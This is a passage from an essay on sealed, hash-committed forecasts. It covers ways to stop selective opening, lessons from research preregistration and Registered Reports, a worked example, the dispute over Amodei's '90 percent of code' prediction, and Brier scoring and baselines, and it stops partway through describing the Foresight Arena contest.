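The ledger, not the forecaster, must number the forecasts. If she writes "forecast 14" inside the hashed text herself, she can seal a hundred different texts that begin this way and later open the one she likes. Without a ledger, she could include the hash of each commitment in the next one, as Haber and Stornetta did with certificates, but she could also keep several such chains and later show only the best.

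A forecast that isn't revealed by its deadline should count as wrong. If it is a probability forecast, it should receive the worst score the scale allows, because any milder penalty would give forecasters a reason to hide their worst misses. This rule is hard on someone who loses her salt, falls ill, or stays silent to protect the public. In the last case, she can avoid most of the penalty by sealing the event and probability separately from the dangerous reasoning and revealing only those. Allowing exceptions for good excuses would require a judge, and forecasters would invent excuses to hide bad misses.

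If a forecaster may name as many rising companies as she likes, she can keep adding names until the list includes a few winners. Fixing the length at twenty prevents this, because each weak name takes the place of a better one. But it doesn't limit the number of lists, and the 1,024 lists in the earlier example were all the same length.

Some schemes try to force predictions open instead of penalizing predictors who don't reveal them. The developer shabda outlines one for Twitter in *Predic-tweet*. The predictor publishes a hash and an encrypted copy of the prediction, which any two of three parties can unlock: the predictor, a notary, and an "oracle" whose only job is to publish keys on a fixed schedule. Once the oracle has published its key, the notary can open the prediction even if the predictor objects. The predictor and notary can still suppress it if both stay silent. The project page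 gives a design but no working program. Even a perfect version would reveal only the predictions entered into it, so a cheat could open a second account.

### Deposits

A forecaster could pay a deposit with each commitment and get it back when she opens the commitment, whether her prediction was right or wrong. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) analyzes this idea for auctions, where the seller is the one tempted to hide commitments.

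In the basic auction, every bidder first sends a commitment to a bid and then reveals it. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's minimum price, whichever is greater. An unrevealed bid counts as zero, so the seller can commit to fake bids and reveal them only when doing so increases revenue. Suppose there is a single real buyer, who values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the minimum price is 1. An honest seller earns 1, but a dishonest seller can earn more by committing to a fake bid of 2. If the buyer bids 2, the seller reveals the fake bid, the buyer wins the tie, and the price rises to 2. If the buyer bids 1, the seller conceals the fake bid and sells for 1, so the dishonest seller earns 3/2 on average.

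Ferreira and Weinberg add a rule that anyone who conceals a bid must pay the winner a fine of 1. The seller still earns 2 from the high buyer, but nets 0 from the low buyer either way: concealing the fake bid brings in 1 and incurs the fine of 1, while revealing it loses the sale. The average falls to 1, so the seller gains nothing by cheating.

They prove that a moderate fine, equal to the best minimum price, always works when very high valuations are sufficiently rare, however many bidders take part. But no fine is enough if, for example, the chance that the buyer would pay more than x is 1/x for every x above 1. The seller can then submit a rising series of very large fake bids, reveal those below the buyer's bid and conceal the rest. The seller pays fines so rarely, and earns so much from the sales that trigger them, that its average revenue has no limit.

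A good record brings a forecaster money or influence. A cheat could seal all 1,024 possible lists of answers to ten yes-or-no questions and open only the correct one, losing the deposits on the other 1,023. If a perfect record is worth $1 million to her, each deposit must exceed about $978 to deter her. If the rules let her seal each answer separately, she has to hide only ten commitments, so each deposit must exceed $100,000. An honest forecaster must lock up the same sum for each commitment, perhaps until 2040. Nobody knows in advance what a reputation will be worth, so it is hard to tell whether any particular deposit is large enough to prevent cheating.

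An auction seller who reveals a fake bid that is too high loses a sale, but a forecaster loses nothing by revealing a wrong forecast under a name that nobody connects with her. She can seal the 1,024 lists under 1,024 names, open them all, recover every deposit, and promote the name with the perfect score. Making her forfeit the deposit for each wrong forecast would stop this, but it would also turn the deposit into a bet.

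### One identity per person

A ledger that checks passports can limit each person to one account. This stops one person from sealing lists under 1,024 names, but it doesn't stop 1,024 friends from each sealing one list and agreeing to share the proceeds. It also doesn't help if the audience notices only the people who did well. If 1,024 honest people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, on average one of them gets every answer right, and that person will attract attention. So the audience needs to know how many people took part as well as how many forecasts each of them sealed.

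Checking identities would also drive away people who, like George and Quirrell, want to stay anonymous. A custodian could check names privately and publish only a number for each forecaster, which would prevent duplicate accounts as long as the custodian is careful and honest.

### Gracia's sealed bets

The most developed protocol of this kind comes from Loxyn, a company in Lyon whose program picks out biomedical research topics that are about to grow. Loxyn sells the program's lists and keeps its design secret. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026), published on 24 October 2026, sets out how to judge such a program and seals six of Loxyn's lists. Gracia discloses a financial interest in the company.

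Many organizations publish lists of emerging topics, but in a survey of public sources in September 2026, Gracia found no commercial provider or public program that had published an evaluation of its own past lists. Academics had done only slightly better. In 2020, one team named ten research communities that it expected to grow exceptionally and said it would score them once 2021 data were available, but Gracia could not find the scores. Those forecasts were public from the start, so making a forecast public does not ensure that a miss will be reported.

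A bet in this protocol starts with a "photograph", a date on which the program freezes its candidates, meaning all the topics from which it may choose. The program then fills exactly twenty places. A fixed rule decides what became of each topic. If n(Y) is the number of records about the topic in the PubMed database in year Y, the year of the photograph, the topic is

a champion if n(Y+3) ≥ 3 × n(Y−1) and n(Y+3) ≥ 100

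a failure if n(Y+3) ≤ 0.7 × n(Y−1)

and otherwise gets no verdict. The rule measures how much people write about a topic, so a passing fashion can be a champion.

The protocol compares each list with the expected result of twenty random picks from the same candidates. More than one in five of the program's candidates become champions, compared with about one in 70 of all the topics that Loxyn tracks. A comparison with all topics would therefore credit the final ranking with success that came from the choice of candidates. The protocol also sets a ceiling, which is the number of champions that a perfect forecaster could have fitted into the available places.

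For the two newest bets, Gracia seals each of the twenty places on the list separately. Each place has its own salt, and a public file lists the twenty hashes, so Gracia can open one place without exposing the other nineteen. A hash of all the candidate topics lets the company prove later which ones were available. A manifest of the hashes gets a Bitcoin timestamp through OpenTimestamps.

If nobody knew how many places there were, opening them one at a time would make selective opening easy. If topics rose and fell independently, random picks from the candidates would produce at least one champion among twenty places more than 99 percent of the time. A single opened champion would therefore be almost no evidence of skill, but the public file shows readers that nineteen other places exist.

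### What the program did on past data

Gracia first applied the protocol to the years 2017 to 2022, with twenty places a year:

| Choice of 120 places | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from all tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Random, from the program's candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The program | 85 | 3 |
| Most champions possible | 114 | |

One of the three failures was COVID-19, whose literature shrank after the pandemic. A topic can be a champion in several years, so the 85 champion places contain only 63 different topics. Under nine other versions of the rule, the program still found between 2.5 and 5 times as many champions as chance would.

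These results are not forecasts, because Gracia developed the program over months on these same years, with the outcomes known. Gracia says that no claim about future performance should rest on them. To test how much trying many methods could have inflated the result by chance, Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and each time kept the best result from all the methods the company had tried. The best result was never more than 47 champions, so trying many methods does not explain the actual 85. Knowledge of the outcomes could still have shaped the design in subtler ways that the test cannot rule out, and outsiders cannot rebuild the program to look for them.

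A comparison with eight research funders has the same limitation. About 71 percent of the program's places went to champions, compared with 21 to 36 percent for the topics named in the most grants from each funder. Grants were matched only by exact topic name, which may be unfair to those that describe a topic in other words. Funders also do not choose projects to make a literature grow.

### The six bets due in 2029 and 2030

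Gracia will judge bets 1 to 5 in early 2029, when PubMed has finished indexing 2028. These bets all use candidates from 30 June 2025. Bet 6 uses candidates from 30 June 2026 and is due in early 2030. Only bets 5 and 6 test exactly the program that scored 85; the first four test other versions. The company validated the version in bet 2 with a check that accidentally used data from after the photographs. Gracia discovered the mistake after sealing the bet and let it stand.

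Five lists for one date give the company five chances to have a good one. Gracia limits the temptation to reveal only that list by stating now that claims about future performance rest on bets 5 and 6. Gracia has also fixed how the results will be interpreted. Random picks should yield about 4.5 champions and 2.5 failures in twenty places, though the final figures will come from the sealed candidates. The program's past rate would yield about 14 champions and 0.5 failures. If a list matches that rate, the past results were not too optimistic. If it beats chance but falls short of the past rate, the past results were too optimistic. If it doesn't beat chance, Gracia promises to publish that the earlier success was an artifact of hindsight.

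With independent topics, twenty random candidates would include 14 or more champions roughly once in 140,000 draws. A company that wanted to cheat could seal that many random lists in under a second, so the result will be impressive only if there are no other lists. Readers have to take part of that on trust. The six bets are in manifests 19, 53 and 54. The company has published timestamp proofs for these three but shows their contents only under agreement, and an outsider cannot check what the other manifests contain. The best protection is that the paper prints the hashes of all six lists, with the dates of their verdicts, so readers would have good reason to ignore a seventh list if Loxyn announced one in 2029.

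Gracia declares that some earlier lists exist. Between 25 August and 1 September 2026, the company sealed versions of the first four bets that listed the same topic more than once. It withdrew them, sealed replacements on 1 September, and recorded each withdrawal in a later manifest, leaving the old timestamps in place. Gracia argues that this was legitimate because nobody outside the company had seen the lists and the verdicts were more than two years away. That is reasonable, and readers who know about the withdrawals can discount a withdrawn list if someone later presents it as a success.

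Gracia discloses less where disclosure might help competitors. One plan, hashed before the calculation, included a commitment to print results for lists of sixty places as well as twenty. The paper omits the figures for sixty and notes the omission in its register of corrections. It also omits ten checks whose descriptions would reveal the design, but reports that three of them had poor or inconclusive results. Readers at least know that these results are missing, but they cannot assess them.

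The bets have two other weaknesses. The company sealed the first five 14 to 15 months after the snapshot of the literature they were based on. By then the literature of 2025 was complete, the company's staff had read it, and part of the growth that the bets are about had already happened. Also, although Gracia says the program ignores anything published after the snapshot, one of its inputs dates from later. Bet 6 is less affected because the company sealed it only about three months after its snapshot.

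The other weakness is that no third party holds the lists, so readers have to trust Gracia's promise to open them. Anyone can look up the hashes and the date, so it would be easy to notice if Gracia didn't open them in 2029, and readers could fairly count that as a failure. For future bets, Gracia plans to have a third party run the program or hold the sealed material.

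## Preregistration compared with sealed prediction

A researcher can do something similar to selective opening by analyzing the same data in many ways, reporting the analysis that worked, and claiming to have expected the result all along. The usual remedy is preregistration, which means recording the hypotheses and the plan for testing them before seeing the data. Researchers have compared many preregistrations with the resulting papers, so we know much more about how well people keep to a preregistration than about how well they keep to a sealed forecast.

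### What a preregistration fixes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether sitting by a bright lamp each morning improves sleep. A full preregistration fixes four things:

- The hypothesis: people who use the lamp will sleep longer than people who don't.
- The data: 200 volunteers, leaving out anyone who skips more than five mornings.
- The analysis: a comparison of the two groups' average hours of sleep in the fourth week.
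- The decision rule: the hypothesis counts as supported if the lamp group sleeps longer and p < 0.05, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up less than one time in 20 if the lamp did nothing.

Without a plan, she could also measure how quickly people fell asleep, how often they woke, their mood and their alertness, and report whichever result passed. If the lamp does nothing and the five measures are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

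1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

A researcher can raise the chance of a false positive by dropping volunteers whose results don't fit or by stopping the study when the numbers look good. Researchers call this p-hacking. In *The file-drawer problem is unfixable, and that's OK*, the behavioral scientist Simonsohn (2016) recalls that he and his colleagues had shown that a little p-hacking produces a false positive more than 60 percent of the time. People can do it without meaning to, because seeing the data influences which analysis seems sensible. A researcher who preregisters a study can still explore the data, but readers can tell which results she predicted and which she found by looking.

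A sealed forecast commits the forecaster to a claim about the world, but usually not to a method. The engineer's colleagues did not need to know why she expected the app to be late. A researcher who preregisters a study has to commit to a method because she produces the evidence that will test her hypothesis. Preregistrations seldom give probabilities, so they can't show whether a researcher's confidence is well calibrated. They also don't have to be secret, although many researchers want to keep their plans from rivals until they publish.

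### Private entries on OSF and AsPredicted

Two websites offer that secrecy. They also give users a date from a third party, which the authors who hashed plans on their own computers lacked. The larger is the Open Science Framework (OSF), run by a charity called the Center for Open Science. According to its *Registration and Preregistration FAQ's*, nobody can edit or delete a registration, but the author can embargo it, which keeps it private for up to four years. The site then makes it public.

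An author can still withdraw a registration. According to the help page *Withdraw a Registration*, this permanently removes the plan and its files but leaves the title, the contributors' names and the author's reason, if one was given. Readers would therefore see that a forecast had been withdrawn but could no longer read it.

On AsPredicted, the other site, an author who never publishes the study can keep the entry private forever. Simonsohn explains that the site exists to stop p-hacking, not to reveal abandoned studies. The Wharton Credibility Lab, which runs the site, announced several changes in October 2025, none of them to this rule. One change, described in the lab's *Platforms Redesign* (2025), lets authors put names and places in square brackets to hide them from readers until the authors lift their anonymity.

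An author can file several plans and show only one. *The paper is the preregistration of the replication*, a blog post by a social scientist, gives the example of a researcher who plans three papers from one survey and preregisters five hypotheses for each. Once the data are in, she writes only the paper with the most impressive results. Readers can check that paper against its plan, but they don't learn about the other two planned papers or their ten hypotheses. On OSF, the unused plans would become public within four years unless she withdrew them, but readers would have to search for them.

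The post also describes some psychologists who were unusually open about this. They posted four preregistrations, including two for studies they had left out of their paper, and explained why they had omitted them. They thought one study might have failed to show the predicted effects because of its timing. The blogger was not convinced, since researchers can nearly always find a reason to set aside a disappointing study once they know the result.

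AsPredicted defends its rule by arguing that fewer authors would preregister if publication were forced. Simonsohn adds that hiding whole studies is too expensive to be a serious problem. Only about one study in 20 will seem to find an effect that doesn't exist, so a paper with four such studies would leave about 76 failed ones unpublished. This argument is fair for experiments, which take money and volunteers, but it doesn't apply to forecasts, because Simonsohn estimates that an AsPredicted entry takes only five minutes to write.

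Neither site suits a dangerous text. Both need a readable copy to publish, which makes their operators custodians, and OSF's four-year limit is too short for a forecast about 2040. A forecaster can avoid both problems by registering a salted hash on OSF and making that entry public at once. OSF continues to offer preregistration, but its private projects, a separate feature for storing files, are not a reliable alternative because the charity can no longer afford them. According to the Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing*, users have been unable to create new ones since 16 November 2026. Existing projects become read-only after 19 February 2027, and the charity expects to remove the private ones later, with a year's notice.

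### How often researchers keep to their plans

Medicine has the longest experience with preregistration, because the law in many countries requires researchers to register clinical trials and name the outcomes they will measure. In late 2015 a team based at Oxford checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against the plans made before the trials began (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). All five journals had endorsed a guideline that tells authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. The team counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the switch.

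Even so, 58 of the 67 trials broke the guideline. The papers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes, which are meant to decide whether a treatment works, and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 outcomes that the authors had added without saying so, an average of more than five per trial. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters sent to them. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days.

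Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge motives, but other work suggests that the changes often make the results look better. Goldacre's team cites a 2015 review in which eight studies had examined this, and outcome switching favored statistically significant results in half of the trials. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a review from November 2026, describes a study of stroke trials in which negative findings tended to be omitted and positive ones added.

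In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They found 38 plans and set 11 aside, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each had at least one change that was not fully disclosed, most often to the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12).

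Some of these changes were trivial. Claesen and colleagues counted typing errors, and one disclosed change was a sample of 81 children instead of 80. But they gave authors the benefit of the doubt whenever a plan was vague, which made a vaguer plan easier to keep, just as a vaguer forecast is easier to get right.

More recent studies have found much the same:

- In *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* (2026), which covers studies that track health before and after a new policy or program, 31 of 42 studies departed from their planned outcomes. The authors of those studies justified 56 of the 202 discrepancies.
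- In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of preregistered articles included hypotheses that were not in the plan. It also cites a study of 459 registered psychology papers, of which 52 percent left out a planned hypothesis and 57 percent added a new one.
- The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis in which 15 of 92 preregistered studies had kept to their plans entirely.

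One reason is that few people check. Goldacre's team needed between one and seven hours to check each trial. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 preregistered articles with published peer reviews, which found that only 18 percent of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration. *Psychological Science* has since stopped awarding the badge. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, the journal's editors were responding largely to evidence of poorly reported changes, and they now plan to examine preregistered papers more closely. A well-worded sealed forecast is quicker to audit because it should take minutes to resolve.

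Public registries also show how much never gets reported. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) checked randomized trials that economists had registered eight or nine years earlier and found reported results for 42 percent of the hypotheses. Of those results, 64 percent were null, meaning that the trial had found no clear effect, which suggests that the economists were not simply hiding their failures.

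The team then ran an experiment on the economists. Emailing them a blank form and encouraging them to report the missing results had no effect on how many appeared. Sending a form already filled in with what the team had found raised the share of hypotheses with results by about six percentage points, and the new results were null as often as the old ones. Economists who explained a gap often said they had never collected the data or had not got around to the analysis, so much of the missing reporting seems to come from neglect. A forecaster may be just as forgetful, so she should name someone to follow up with her on the opening date.

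### Registered Reports

A journal that waits for the results before deciding whether to publish gives researchers a reason to find something exciting. In 2013 the journal *Cortex* introduced a format called the Registered Report, which removes that reason. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains the process. The authors submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the plan can answer it. If they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. The authors can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but they can add other analyses afterward. More than 300 journals now offer the format.

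*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, a newer study in sport and exercise science, found a smaller gap, with support for 79 percent of hypotheses in ordinary papers and 54 percent in Registered Reports. In a narrower version of that comparison, the difference was not statistically significant.

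Honest reporting may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose the format for ideas they are less sure of. But it is implausible that 96 percent of hypotheses are right, especially in a field where many published findings fail to replicate.

Evidence is mixed on whether a plan has the same effect without the promise to publish. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones without preregistration, and the preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. But in parapsychology, which investigates claims such as telepathy, *Study preregistration* reports statistically significant results for 16 percent of hypotheses from one registry, against 47 percent in papers without preregistration. However, only 38 of the registry's 53 studies designed to test a hypothesis had posted results.

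Registered Reports stop journals from selecting papers by their results, so authors no longer have to p-hack to get published. Authors can still abandon an accepted study, although the editor will know that it existed, and the format doesn't affect studies that authors never submit.

An editor who promises to publish any result can't use the result to judge the work, so reviewers have to judge the plan alone. The authors therefore have to show their reasoning to strangers early, which is awkward for a forecaster whose reasoning is an infohazard. She could show it to reviewers she trusts, but then more people would know the secret. Or she could show reviewers only the forecast and its resolution criteria. They could then check that the wording was clear and covered every outcome, but not whether the reasoning was good.

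### What a confidential forecaster can borrow

The most useful thing to borrow from preregistration is a decision rule that states in advance which conclusion each outcome will support. *Conformal Kelly* (Ryan, 2026) shows how such a rule helps when an idea disappoints. An AI agent had tried about 200 versions of an investment rule on market data from 2016 to 2021, and Ryan kept the data from 2022 to 2024 out of the search. Before testing two versions on the later data, Ryan registered nine portfolios to compare them with, ten measures, a prediction about growth, and the conclusion that each outcome would support.

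The two versions grew by 8.5 and 7.0 percent a year, while a portfolio split equally among the same funds grew by 9.5 percent. But the ranges that the investment rule relies on, which should contain the actual return 75 percent of the time, contained it 74.5 percent of the time. An author without a registered rule could have built the whole paper on that success, but under Ryan's registered rule the overall result was a partial refutation.

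Ryan then noticed two large errors that the registered test had missed because they canceled out. The ranges had contained the return only 59 percent of the time in 2022 and 84 percent of the time afterward. Ryan calls this the paper's most informative observation and says that it was not part of the plan. An author who fixes a rule in advance can't choose a flattering test later, but the chosen test may still be a poor one.

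A forecaster can also list the observations that would change her mind if they came before the deadline. A researcher usually gets her data at the end, but a forecaster may have to hold a view about strategy for years while news comes in. If she has written down what would count against her view, she can't explain away bad news as easily, and the people who act on her advice know what to watch for.

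The last practice to borrow from preregistration is a record of amendments, because plans change. The US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every version of an entry, which allowed Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, to compare the earliest and latest versions of the entries for 54 trials. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), an audit of published claims that shrinking an AI model had not harmed it, records each departure from its plan as a dated amendment. Where one of Singh's own decisions moved the main result, the paper also reports the direction, so readers can discount the result accordingly. Goldacre's team likewise disclosed that they had added two outcomes to their own study after it began.

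### A worked example

In December 2026 an analyst advises a foundation to pay for security repairs at hospitals now, instead of waiting for a new government repair fund. Her reasoning describes a flaw that attackers could use, so she can't publish it. Nobody can mark "repair now" true or false, but the advice depends on two expectations that people can check: attacks will be common in 2027, and the fund will be slow. She writes this rule into her forecast:

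| Situation at the end of 2027 | Verdict | Her probability |
|---|---|---|
| The fund has paid no hospital, and cyberattacks have made at least 20 hospitals cancel operations | Supported | 60% |
| The fund has paid no hospital, and the number is 10 to 19 | Undecided | 15% |
| The fund has paid a hospital, or the number is below 10 | Failed | 25% |

The numbers will come from the health ministry's published count. She leaves out hospitals the foundation has helped, because successful repairs would otherwise make her advice look wrong.

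Next she lists two events that would make her drop the advice early: the fund starts paying before July, or the software's maker repairs the flaw. Mentioning the repair openly would reveal the secret, so she puts that condition in a second file with her reasoning. She salts and hashes both files and posts the hashes as entries 1 and 2 in her public ledger. Entry 1 is due to be opened on 1 March 2028.

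In May 2027 the ministry announces that it will stop publishing its count. She writes an amendment that replaces the ministry's count with a hospital association's count for the whole year. The amendment states that she has already seen the ministry's figure for the first three months, which was four hospitals, and that the change favors her because the association also counts clinics. She posts the amendment's hash as entry 3, labeled as an amendment to entry 1 with the same opening date. Her audience now knows when she made a change, but doesn't know what she changed.

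On 1 March she opens entries 1 and 3. The fund has paid nobody, and the association counted 23 hospitals, five of them clinics. Under the amended rule her forecast is supported. A reader who excludes the clinics gets 18, which makes the verdict undecided. If she had quietly swapped one source for the other, that reader would have seen only a threshold of 20 and a count of 23.

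## Scoring opened forecasts: clear wording, baselines and sample size

The analyst's readers could argue about five clinics because her forecast named a threshold, a period and a source. Many predictions are much less specific, so people will disagree about whether they came true even if the forecaster seals and opens them perfectly.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". His forecast has a number and a deadline, but he did not say whose code he meant or what counts as writing it.

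That October, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, judged the prediction false, even on what Redwood considered the charitable reading, which covers only Anthropic's own code. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged (added to the code that other employees use). If every useful line counts, including scripts run only once, Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50.

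Amodei disagreed, saying on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and for many of its customers. The Information had applied it to all code everywhere and asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F. Daring Fireball's blogger had expected to laugh at the prediction a year after it was made, but *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that it might well be true if one counts lines of code.

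The published figures also measure different things, so better data would not have settled this. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* gives 70 to 90 percent, but for code written with the tool's "assistance", which could include much human work. DX, a company that measures software teams, asked developers at more than 500 organizations what share of their merged code AI had written, and their estimates for early 2026 averaged about 30 percent. The State of AI cites a report from Anthropic that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, but that figure does not show whether the share had reached 90 percent.

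Amodei could have sealed something like this instead:

> I give a 65 percent chance that AI models will write at least 90 percent of the lines that Anthropic merges into its production code from 1 to 31 August 2025. A line counts as AI-written if a model produced it and nobody changed it before the merge. Deleted lines and files that a conventional program generates do not count. The source is the first figure that Anthropic publishes on this basis by 31 December 2025. If there is none, the judge named below will classify 500 lines drawn at random from that month's merges.

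The 65 percent is Redwood Research's interpretation of how confident Amodei was that it would happen within six months. As the head of the company, he could promise the judge access to the code, but an outsider would need a public source.

The new wording is easy to judge but may miss what listeners cared about. Amodei complained on the podcast that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers, and he called a share of lines of code "a very weak criterion". Redwood Research also thinks it is a poor measure of productivity, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A forecaster whose advice depends on how many engineers a company will need should forecast that number.

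### Fixing the rules and the judge at sealing

The resolution criteria have to go inside the hashed file, so that the forecaster can't choose a favorable interpretation after the event. With a public question, strangers help find ambiguities in the wording. On the prediction site Manifold, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* acquired a note on which years' contests qualified, and its title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". Nobody can ask for such a clarification when the text is sealed. The forecaster can instead show a draft to two people she trusts and ask each separately how it would resolve under half a dozen awkward outcomes she has invented. If they disagree about any of the outcomes, she should rewrite the draft before she hashes it. When even the question is too dangerous to show anyone, she has to test the wording alone, which works less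 well.

She should also publish the judge's name next to the hash, along with a deputy's in case the judge dies or declines. Otherwise, she could ask around after the opening until she finds a judge who agrees with her. The judges of Amodei's forecast included Amodei himself and a chatbot built by his company. The named judge does not have to see the text until it opens. If there are two judges, she also needs a rule for disagreements. Manifold's market resolves to yes if either Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano acknowledges that an AI has succeeded, so a split decision counts as a yes.

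### The Brier score

Once the judge has ruled, the forecaster needs a score that depends on how confident she was. The most common one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If she gives an event the probability p, and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, her score for that forecast is

(p − x)²

and her overall score is the average. Lower is better. The engineer who gave an 80 percent chance that her company's app would be late scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when it was late, and would have scored 0.64 if it had been on time. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. If Redwood Research's estimate is right, the 65 percent forecast above would have scored 0.65² = 0.4225.

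The square matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose she believes that an event has probability q but reports p. By her own lights, the score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on her report. The term before it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so she expects the lowest score if she reports exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

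A simpler score, the absolute gap between the forecast p and the outcome x, can reward exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so, her expected gap is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100 percent, it improves to 0.30. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration worsens her expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

The proof assumes that she wants a low average score. If only the best forecaster in a large field wins a prize, she may do better by exaggerating and hoping to get lucky, because second place wins nothing. Someone who seals forecasts in the hope of one spectacular success has the same temptation to exaggerate.

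With more than two possible outcomes, the forecaster adds up the squared gaps for all of them, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. The analyst who advised the foundation gave 60 percent to "supported", 15 to "undecided" and 25 to "failed". If the clinics count, her forecast was supported and she scores

(0.6 − 1)² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 0.245

If they don't, the verdict is undecided and she scores

0.6² + (0.15 − 1)² + 0.25² = 1.145

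The choice of source therefore makes a difference of 0.9, far more than she could have gained by improving her probabilities.

### Calibration and resolution

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split an average Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by their stated probability. Group k contains n_k forecasts at probability p_k, and a fraction o_k of those events happened. Across all N forecasts the fraction is o. Then

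Brier score = o(1 − o) + (1/N) Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)²

The first part, uncertainty, depends only on the events and is greatest when half of them happen. The second measures calibration and is zero if the events in every group happened as often as she said they would. The third, resolution, measures how well she separated the events that happened from those that didn't, and is unrelated to resolving a question. It is subtracted because higher resolution is better.

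Suppose she makes ten forecasts at 80 percent, of which seven come true, and ten at 20 percent, of which one does. Eight of the twenty events happened, so o = 0.4.

uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

calibration error: ½(0.8 − 0.7)² + ½(0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01

resolution: ½(0.7 − 0.4)² + ½(0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09

Her score is 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.16. A colleague who said 40 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.24, because giving the same answer to every question doesn't tell the events apart. Calibration alone is therefore not enough to decide whom to listen to.

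The calibration figure is unreliable when each group contains few forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten forecasts at 80 percent, often only seven will come true, so these twenty forecasts give little reason to think she is overconfident.

### The missing baseline

A score of 0.16 is hard to interpret unless you know how difficult the questions were. Anyone can score close to zero by predicting near-certain events, such as the sun rising. The usual remedy is to subtract the forecaster's score from that of a baseline, ideally what well-informed people believed on the day she sealed the forecast.

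A sealed forecast makes this especially difficult, because nobody could ask those people the question while it was secret. Asking them after the opening doesn't help much, since people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how strongly they expected it. When the analyst opens her forecast, she may hear that everyone in the field saw the attacks coming, and she will have no way to show otherwise.

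If only the forecaster's opinion is sensitive, she can publish the question and seal the probability. Readers can then point out problems with the wording, and other people can forecast the same event, which provides a baseline.

If the question itself has to stay secret, she can look for a related public forecast or market price on the sealing date and copy it into the file, with the time and the number of people behind it. The number of people matters, and it varies widely. Metaculus has listed about 1,700 forecasters on when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive, but only 18 on how many leading AI labs will mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines by the end of 2034. She has to choose the baseline before the outcome is known, or she could later pick whichever public forecast makes her look best. An archived page or the market's own price history lets readers check that she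 copied the forecast or price correctly.

Public questions seldom match private ones exactly. Suppose a market asks whether attacks will disrupt at least 25 hospitals, while the analyst's threshold is 20. If attacks disrupt 22, her confident yes and the market's confident no can both score well. For a fair comparison, she can seal a second probability for the market's exact question and compare that one with the market's.

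Often there is no public question, and creating one would give the subject away. If the question alone is harmless, she could hide it among twenty questions that she asks a group of forecasters. If it is dangerous, she could ask a few trusted people to write down their own probabilities before they see hers, though this tells more people the secret. Otherwise she has to use a mechanical baseline, such as last year's number of attacks or the random picks that Gracia uses. Mechanical baselines are easy to set in advance, but a forecaster can beat one just by knowing what every expert in the field knows.

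### Foresight Arena

A contest for AI forecasters shows how scoring works when the baseline problem does not arise. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a system in which AI agents seal probabilities for questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders there buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. A program on a public blockchain runs each round:

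1. It opens a round of about seven yes-or-no questions, chosen because people are trading heavily on them.
2. Before a deadline, each agent submits a hash of the round number, its probabilities and a salt.
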